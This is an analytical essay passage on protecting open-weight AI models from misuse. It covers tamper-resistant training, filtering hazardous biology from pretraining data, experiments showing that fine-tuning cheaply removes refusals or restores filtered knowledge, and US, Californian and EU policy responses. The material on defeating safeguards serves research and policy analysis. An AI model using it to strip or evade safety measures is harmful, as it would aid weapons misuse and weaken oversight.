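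People who want to misuse a model can also choose an unprotected one. Protecting one model therefore deters misuse only if it is noticeably more capable than the unprotected ones, and a safeguard that makes it worse at ordinary tasks, as TAR did, reduces that advantage.

### Unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list tamper-resistant training among the open technical problems for open-weight models. Existing methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, so one suggestion is to train against a wider variety. Others are to run the training for much longer or to begin it during pretraining. Researchers have also tried teaching models false beliefs about dangerous procedures, but these beliefs don't carry over reliably to new situations and can disturb the model's other knowledge.

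Most studies of tamper resistance test safeguards against fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a model, merging it with another, compressing it or training a second model to copy it. Nobody yet knows which combinations of these attacks a tester must try, and trying them all is impractical.

Casper and colleagues are unsure whether developers can make models resistant enough to fine-tuning to create a meaningful barrier. If the computing costs only tens of dollars, finding suitable training data might be the greater obstacle, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle it would be. They also say that training a finished model may not remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough, in which case the developer would have to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start.

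## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can't explain it, even with all its refusals removed. Developers can aim for this through pretraining data filtering, which means removing text on hazardous subjects before training. Refusals are as easy to remove from a filtered model as from any other, but the filtered model should know less about those subjects.

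O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran the main public test of this idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. They trained models from scratch with and without filtering the data, to see what the filter changed.

### Two filters

Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. The makers of the WMDP test had collected about 24,000 research papers on biology close to hazardous knowledge. The team used an AI model to list key terms from these papers, then used software to search every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed this check and stayed in.

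Documents with two or more of the terms could then go to a classifier, a small language model trained to separate this kind of biology from ordinary biology and other text. The classifier can often tell a public health leaflet about pathogens from a paper on how to make them, which a word list can't do.

The stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. The weaker filter added the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of the documents there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even with the classifier running in both phases.

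The models were weak by current standards. Each was a base model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP biology questions.

### What the filtered models knew

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions. The first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, the researchers hid the options from the model, calculated the length-adjusted probability it assigned to each answer, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

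| Test | Unfiltered | Weaker filter | Stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The filtered models scored about 25% on the biology tests when the answer options were hidden, which is what guessing would score. When the options were shown, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have retained some of the knowledge, or just been good at ruling out implausible answers.

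General ability hardly changed. The higher average score with the weaker filter comes mostly from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

The experiment's setup favoured the filter, though. The word list came from the same papers that the WMDP questions draw on, so the team knew in detail what the test would cover. A developer worried about hazards that nobody has catalogued would have no such guide.

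Anthropic also tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, while useful abilities survived. For example, a model that had scored 55% on a four-option test would drop to 45%, losing a third of its 30-point lead over guessing. The reduction is useful, but most of the measured capability remains.

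### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on the papers behind the WMDP questions. This was a demanding test because the papers cover the same material as the questions. Fine-tuning on them was more effective than fine-tuning on 80,000 of the most relevant documents that the filter had removed.

The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or about 305 million tokens. The team compared them with unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a hazardous subject comes up. By their estimate, filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. They did not compare filtering with TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, because they considered it too resource-intensive and delicate to run. UK AISI's *Frontier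 AI Trends Report* repeats the tenfold figure, but AISI helped run the experiment, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The best evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge is that fine-tuning them on harmless text didn't change their biology scores. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after such fine-tuning. Harmless text had also undone much of TAR's unlearning, which suggests that the facts were still in the weights.

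In absolute terms, the resistance is modest. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. They also describe the same result less favorably, saying that roughly 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance. Casper said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

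The $50 doesn't include the cost of getting suitable text, which may be the harder part. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble good fine-tuning data. Truly hazardous material could be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers used in the experiment.

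This argument is reasonable for a lone novice but weaker for a group that includes trained biologists. Nobody has measured how good the data must be, so a cheap, carelessly collected dataset might be enough.

### Hazardous information in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. To test this, the team had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the WMDP papers that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text itself, and browsing accounted for part of the improvement when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous.

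Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, and they withstood the other attacks better than models with only one of the defences. But every combination failed when the team fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract, and someone who has downloaded the weights can easily do both.

A filtered model should still be less useful to a novice than an unfiltered one. It can explain a paper it is given, but someone has to know which paper to look for and notice if it is the wrong one. How much this limits a novice depends on the quality of the model's search tools, and these experiments did not test a model that did its own searching.

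Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. If so, filtering could help against biological misuse but would do little about harassment or simple scams.

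### Separating harmful from useful knowledge

Much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks, so filtering training data strictly enough to remove the hazardous material also removes useful biology.

Filtering smaller pieces of text may ease this problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article on farming could lose its one sentence about disease and keep the rest. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

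An unfiltered model would need 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

Even the finer filter slightly lowered scores in biology, which is closely related to the subject it removed, though other sciences were unaffected. A developer filtering out virology would probably see a similarly small loss in related subjects, which medical researchers need.

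Filtering may not always be ten times as durable as the alternatives. Rathi and Radford compared it with unlearning applied after training. At 1.8 billion parameters, the most thorough token filter took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning to reverse as unlearning, but document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered documents. The two studies covered different subjects, used different models and compared filtering with different safeguards, so the advantage of document filtering may vary a lot from case to case.

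No filter catches everything, and a model can learn from the hazardous text that remains. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from occasional phrases in them. Rathi and Radford found that an inaccurate classifier can still make an effective filter if the developer sets it to remove more text, although this also removes more harmless text.

### A decision before training

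The developer has to choose what to remove before paying for pretraining, and learns only afterwards whether the choice was right. If the filter missed something important, the developer must either train again or rely on safeguards that fine-tuning can undo. If it removed too much, the developer has a worse product. Small trial runs can reduce this risk, but they may not show what a much larger model would infer from the remaining text.

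Some researchers are trying to avoid the choice by confining hazardous knowledge to one part of the network during training. The developer could then delete that part before release and keep the complete model for trusted users. According to Maiwald and colleagues, researchers have so far applied this to language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

Developers also can't filter training data after a model is released, so existing unfiltered open models will remain available. As with tamper-resistant training, filtering helps only if the new model would otherwise have been more useful to an attacker than the existing ones.

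Several large developers, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, have said they filter hazardous text from training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether a model lacks the hazardous knowledge or its training data was only lightly filtered.

### Models of genes and proteins

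Filtering is already the usual safeguard for open models trained on DNA or protein sequences. Unlike chat models, they predict or generate sequences instead of answering questions, so they have no refusals to remove, and a user needs training in biology to make sense of the output. They also tend to be smaller and cheaper to fine-tune. Most of the data left out is in public databases, so an attacker would not have to commission it from experts.

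Three studies tested whether fine-tuning restores what data filtering had removed. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) both used Evo 2, the DNA model trained without human-infecting viruses. Wei and colleagues call their set of tests BioRiskEval. In the third study, from October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and other institutions trained their own protein models.

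| Study | Result of fine-tuning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Partial recovery | Small effects, and no test of generating sequences |
| Wei and colleagues | Rapid recovery in predicting sequences | Predictions about mutations remained poor |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Almost complete recovery for under $80 | One type of model, trained once at each size |

Black and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next letter of a sequence:

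perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 viruses that the model had never seen, fine-tuning on other human-infecting viruses lowered the median from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. In a test of predicting what mutations would do in an unseen virus, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59. Chance is 0.5, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. The fine-tuning recovered something, but the specialised tool would have been far more useful for that task.

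In the BioRiskEval tests, fine-tuning Evo 2 for less than an hour on one GPU brought its perplexity on a type of virus filtered out of its training data down to the level of harmless sequences from its original training. The researchers also found useful signals in the model's internal activations without any fine-tuning. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a later article by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, adds that Evo 2's predictions about mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, far too low for reliable misuse.

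Neither team could say how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, because no unfiltered version existed. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, and most of it came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed the gap almost entirely, and for the largest model this cost $47 to $79 in computing.

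Permitted data also restored some of the ability. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its predictions about mutations in viral proteins closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery in their language models, but the harmless text they used for fine-tuning was general. Fine-tuning those models on ordinary biology text would be a closer comparison.

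The protein study also makes it possible to estimate how the cost of defeating a filter grows with model size, a figure that the essay on tamper resistance as a moving target could not find for any safeguard. Recovering the ability to predict viral sequences took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. In that essay's formula, cost grows as size to the power k, so

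k = ln(ratio of costs) / ln(ratio of sizes)

which gives a value between about 0.7 and 1.2. At that rate, the computing to reverse the filter in a model 100 times larger than the biggest one would cost somewhere between about $1,200 and $20,000. Two sizes of one kind of protein model are a thin basis for such a projection, and smaller models in the same study suggest a steeper rise. For a chat model, the attacker might also have to spend more on finding the right text than on the computing.

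## How the evidence has been used in policy

The US government cited experiments on removing safety training within a year of the first one. It accepted that people with a model's weights can remove its refusals, but decided against restricting open weights. Few people have disputed the finding in later policy debates, where the disagreement has mostly been about how much danger it creates and what governments could do about it.

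### The NTIA report of July 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its findings in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

Biden's executive order already allowed for safeguards failing. It covered large models that had dangerous abilities or could easily be modified to have them, even if technical safeguards blocked those abilities.

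NTIA used the removal experiments to support a limited claim, that "direct model weight access can allow individuals to strip these safety features". Its endnotes cite *BadLlama* and note that removing the safety training cost under $200. NTIA also warned that people could then distribute the modified model freely, citing a news story about the leak of Meta's first Llama model and a paper on hidden behaviours that survive safety training. Neither source shows people sharing models without refusals, but thousands of such models are now on Hugging Face.

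NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how much more information about biological and other weapons open models provide than closed models or search engines, and cited the RAND experiment by Mouton and colleagues. It then said that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with the internet. This second statement is too firm, because an experiment with 12 teams could not rule out a modest benefit, and the sentence's only endnote gives a possible counterexample from protein research.

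NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting model weights or to rule out ever restricting them. Of the five claims behind the case for restrictions, it accepted that people can remove refusals but found too little evidence of uplift. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and restrict some models if the risks grew enough.

NTIA admitted that waiting for evidence has a drawback, because proof that a model is dangerous might arrive only after its release. It therefore proposed monitoring closed models for early warning, since open models tend to catch up with them. Commenters in 2024 mostly estimated the delay at between six and 18 months. By that test, the warning came in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions against biological misuse. But the companies were being cautious, and had not shown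 that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help.

An appendix illustrates how the thresholds might depend on how much education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and on how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the template suggests that the government consider restricting either the model or the materials. If the materials were heavily regulated, it suggests taking no action over that person, but restricting open weights if a hobbyist with a bachelor's degree could succeed. A refusal rate doesn't measure either factor, because both depend on what people manage to do.

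NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to do much of this monitoring. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely, according to the official summary on BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

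SB 1047 also covered modified copies of models. According to Perkins Coie's *Implications of California Governor Newsom's Veto of AI Safety Bill SB 1047* (2024), if someone spent a further $10 million and substantial computing on fine-tuning, the result became a covered model itself. The bill's "covered model derivatives" included copies modified more cheaply, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that these derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

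Lermen and colleagues removed refusals for under $200, far below the bill's $10 million threshold. The company that released the original model would therefore have remained responsible for a copy without refusals. Bills don't cite experiments, but this rule makes most sense if its drafters expected people to modify models cheaply.

An open-weight developer could hardly have met this duty through safety training alone, and would have had to show that its model was not too dangerous even without refusals. That requirement is reasonable for a very capable model, but it also makes a company answer for what strangers do to its product. The shutdown duty was easier to meet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it applied only to models that developers "directly control", so they would not have had to recall downloaded copies.

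The bill would not have covered the Llama 2 models in the 2023 experiments. A common estimate of training computation is

calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training the largest Llama 2 model took an estimated 8.4 × 10²³ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens), less than 1% of the bill's threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computing power rather than a system's actual risks. He warned, in passages quoted by GZERO Media, that the bill might create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024).

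None of these reasons concerns the removal of refusals. Newsom's point about small models is a good one, since a cost threshold would miss a cheap model that someone had fine-tuned on biology. But it supports a law that covers more models, or chooses them differently, at least as much as it supports having no law.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. It excuses developers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

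A code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply directly addresses the removal of safety training. It calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and for developers to consider how a model is released. Like SB 1047, it sets a requirement without citing particular experiments.

Refusals alone could hardly satisfy this requirement. The developer of an open-weight model with dangerous abilities would need a safeguard that lasts much longer, such as filtered training data. Alternatively, the developer could show that the model isn't dangerous by testing a deliberately modified version.

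EU guidelines also set out when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. In *BadLlama*, fine-tuning cost less than 0.04% as much as pretraining, so it was below that threshold by a factor of more than 800. People who remove a model's refusals would almost never count as new developers under this test. The rule spares small companies these duties when they adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it also lets a modified copy reach the public without being reassessed.

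In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warned against a two-tier system in which regulators scrutinize closed models but exercise little oversight of equally capable open ones. The Act does not require this disparity for the largest models, but enforcement could still produce it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues state that open models' safeguards are easier to remove and that releases are irreversible. They give these as reasons why people have asked whether some open models need special requirements, but they don't answer that question. Australia's government, which had a representative on the advisory panel, notes on its page about their work that the work makes no specific policy recommendations.

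An NPR story carried by WXXI News said that Bengio and colleagues "recommended" testing models' potential for harm before release. They list such tests as an available measure but do not recommend them, which is weaker support for a law than a recommendation would be.

### Marginal risk, step by step

NTIA relies on the idea of marginal risk, as do Bengio and colleagues. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed it into a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which NTIA cites. The framework's steps apply roughly as follows to a novice who wants to use an open chat model without refusals to make a biological weapon.

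1. Identify the threat. The novice uses the model for instructions and for help when experiments fail. A state weapons programme would be a different threat and need its own analysis.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. The novice could use textbooks, papers, search engines or a jailbroken closed model. Biological attacks have been very rare.
3. List the existing defences. These include controls on pathogens, checks on DNA orders, police work and, for closed models, monitoring by the provider.
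4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Fine-tuning experiments show that the model will answer. No published trial has compared novices using such a model with others who have only the internet. The closest laboratory trial, with closed models, found no significant benefit but could not rule one out.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Nobody can recall the model or monitor its use at home, but checks on materials and a faster response to outbreaks would still work.
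6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a small increase in the chance of a pandemic would be too rare for any trial to detect.

The removal experiments contribute mainly to the fourth step, and only to part of it. Suppose a task requires 100 pieces of information. A search engine finds 85 of them, a jailbroken closed model brings the total to 92, and a modified open model brings it to 95. The open model adds only 3 pieces beyond the closed one, but those 3 could still matter a great deal if people usually fail for lack of them.

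NTIA's version of the test also compares a new model with open models already released, because a new rule can't remove those. Under this test, another modified copy of an old Llama adds almost no risk, and what matters is how much the next release would add. NTIA also says that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. Bengio and colleagues share Wallace and colleagues' concern that small increases in risk can add up.

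### Whether to delay a release

Since a developer can release a model later but can't take it back, there is some reason to wait even without proof of harm. A simple way to compare the costs is to say that a delay is worthwhile if

p × (1 − s) × H > b × t

Here p is the chance that waiting would reveal and prevent a disaster, s is the chance that someone else releases an equally dangerous model anyway, H is the harm the disaster would cause, b is the monthly benefit of the release, and t is the delay in months.

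Suppose a release is worth $10 million a month, the delay is six months, and p is the chance that the release leads to a disaster. If p is 2% and nobody else would release a similar model, the delay is worthwhile when the disaster would cost more than $3 billion. If there is an 80% chance that someone else would, the threshold rises to $15 billion. A serious pandemic would cost far more than either. But if p is one in 100,000, with the same 80% chance, the threshold is $30 trillion, roughly a year's output of the US economy. People who disagree about open weights are often disagreeing about p, which can't be estimated from the removal experiments.

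The lack of monitoring strengthens the case for delay, because the developer may learn of misuse only after an attack. The Centre for Future Generations goes slightly too far in arguing that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Years without an attack are at least weak evidence about the safety of the models available in those years, though much weaker evidence about future models.

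Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives a later Epoch estimate of six months to a year. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in cybersecurity. These estimates cover different skills, so they are only rough evidence of a trend, and none is specific to biology. Still, with a gap of about six months, an ability that worries the developers of closed models in January could be available without safeguards by July.

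Nobody has yet shown that a modified open model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. Attackers can also get past the safeguards on closed models. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that removing safeguards is "far cheaper" with public weights. The costs in the 2023 experiments don't support this very well, because Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5, whose weights aren't public, on harmful examples. A better argument for treating public weights differently is that OpenAI could change its service afterwards.

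Restrictions would also interfere with useful work. NTIA warned that they could slow safety research. Some of that research, such as the work on the refusal direction, requires access to the weights. Defenders also need capable models, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its servers.

The most serious practical objection to restricting releases is that other countries also supply open models. In 2024, NTIA pointed out that the risks would persist if those countries kept releasing similar models. By 2026, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (thecounterfactual, 2026), the best open-weight models were Chinese, and even Meta had kept its most capable new model closed. A US ban on domestic releases would then do little to reduce what an attacker could download. Delaying a release helps most when the model would be clearly more dangerous than anything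 already available, but that is also when the developer would gain the most commercially from releasing it.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Chinese models also set off the largest public argument about open weights so far. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models. According to PPC Land, reports followed that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 77 signatories within three days and more than 270 by August 3.

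The signatories accept the main technical point, writing that developers cannot control weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that governments should respond by helping defenders. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and tests, and oppose "premature restrictions". They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

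The letter's security argument, that openness helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, is about software. The letter never mentions biology, where the argument is much less convincing because weaknesses in the human body can't be patched the way software can.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post Anthropic published on July 27 that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help against misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan attacks.

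Amodei was concerned that open models may carry a higher risk of cyber or biological attacks. He feared that capable models might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He did not offer evidence that any model can do this and presented it as a question for testing. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

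David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called this "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that companies would wait in long queues for approval and be at a disadvantage to China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

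The evidence is mixed. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. But that framework is voluntary, which is much weaker than mandatory testing, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls managing the misuse of open models "a shared international interest", but it is easier to agree on that than on a test that could block a release.

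Both sides in this dispute also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios pointed out that Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they also depend on closed models, so commercial interest doesn't predict every company's position.

### Demonstrations in Congress

In late April 2026, NCITE showed some members of the US House of Representatives several models that had been modified so that they no longer refused requests. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market", and that people could use it to build weapons of mass destruction.

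The models are available openly and for free on an ordinary website. This matters for policy because a government can write rules for a known company much more easily than it can police a black market. Ogles was right that the models are easy to get, but the demonstration could not show that they enable anyone to build such weapons.

On June 5, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for better safeguards against biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). In their letter, they called for mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, And Microsoft CEOs Ask Congress*. This would put the main new duty on another industry, but it would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

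### Rules short of a ban

Governments could require developers to test modified versions of a model before releasing its weights. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss. A rule would need to explicitly require testers to remove the model's refusals and try to improve its dangerous skills. Amodei's proposal does not state this requirement.

Such a rule would also need a capability threshold, so that small developers don't pay for tests their models could never fail. Someone other than the developer should probably run or check the tests, because a developer testing its own model has a conflict of interest, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds and methods, and that access to a model should widen as its developer shows that it is safe.

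In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service or gives the weights to approved researchers, and publishes the weights later. NTIA describes this as a way to let risks appear before access widens. Months of ordinary use through a filtered service would reveal little about a copy without filters or refusals, so the approved researchers would need permission to fine-tune the model. Staging also gives only a limited time to find risks, because publishing the weights at the last stage is as irreversible as publishing them immediately.

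Hosting rules could require sites such as Hugging Face to remove models whose makers advertise them for harmful purposes, or to check who downloads them. Files would still circulate outside these sites. Mistral, a French developer, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The creator of one refusal-removal program told NPR that he is preparing for hosting sites to take modified models down.

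Making models without refusals harder to find could deter casual users. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told NTIA that most public files remain obscure unless a platform helps people discover them. NTIA also notes that takedowns may work better for very large models, because their users tend to rely on commercial data centres. Deciding what to remove is difficult, because a rule against every model without refusals would also affect security researchers and people who dislike being refused.

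The essay by thecounterfactual proposes several levels of US intervention against foreign open-weight models, most of which would apply only if the government first found that the models posed an unacceptable biological risk. This condition avoids restricting models based only on experiments that remove safety training, but it requires the government to test foreign models quickly, after their weights are already public.

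In August 2026, RAND (2026) announced a strategy that combines nine measures, arguing that no single safeguard is enough. The measures vary in how well they would work against someone who runs a modified model on their own computer.

| RAND's measures | Number | Effect on a user with a modified model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models | 3 | Little, if a capable model is already public |
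| Screen products and customers for biological materials | 1 | Works as usual |
| Early warning, tracing attacks and rapid response to outbreaks | 3 | Work as usual |
| Monitor AI use and share warning signs | 2 | Monitoring misses the user, but suppliers or police may notice something |

RAND cautions that some measures will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. The announcement states that AI is already lowering the barriers to biological attacks, which is a stronger claim than the trial evidence on novices supports. The case for several of these measures doesn't depend on that claim, because outbreak detection is useful against natural diseases too.

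DNA synthesis screening has unusually broad support. In screening, a company that makes DNA to order compares each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Some American suppliers do this voluntarily, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Mandatory screening would extend these checks to all domestic suppliers, and they would apply whether the attacker's instructions came from a modified Llama, a closed model or a textbook.

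It would not stop someone who already has a pathogen. In January 2026, as thecounterfactual recounts, police and the FBI raided a house in Las Vegas that contained laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquid. The house was linked to an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, where investigators had earlier found thousands of vials of biological material, including potential pathogens. Police had known of possible connections to Las Vegas since 2023 but found the house only after a separate tip.
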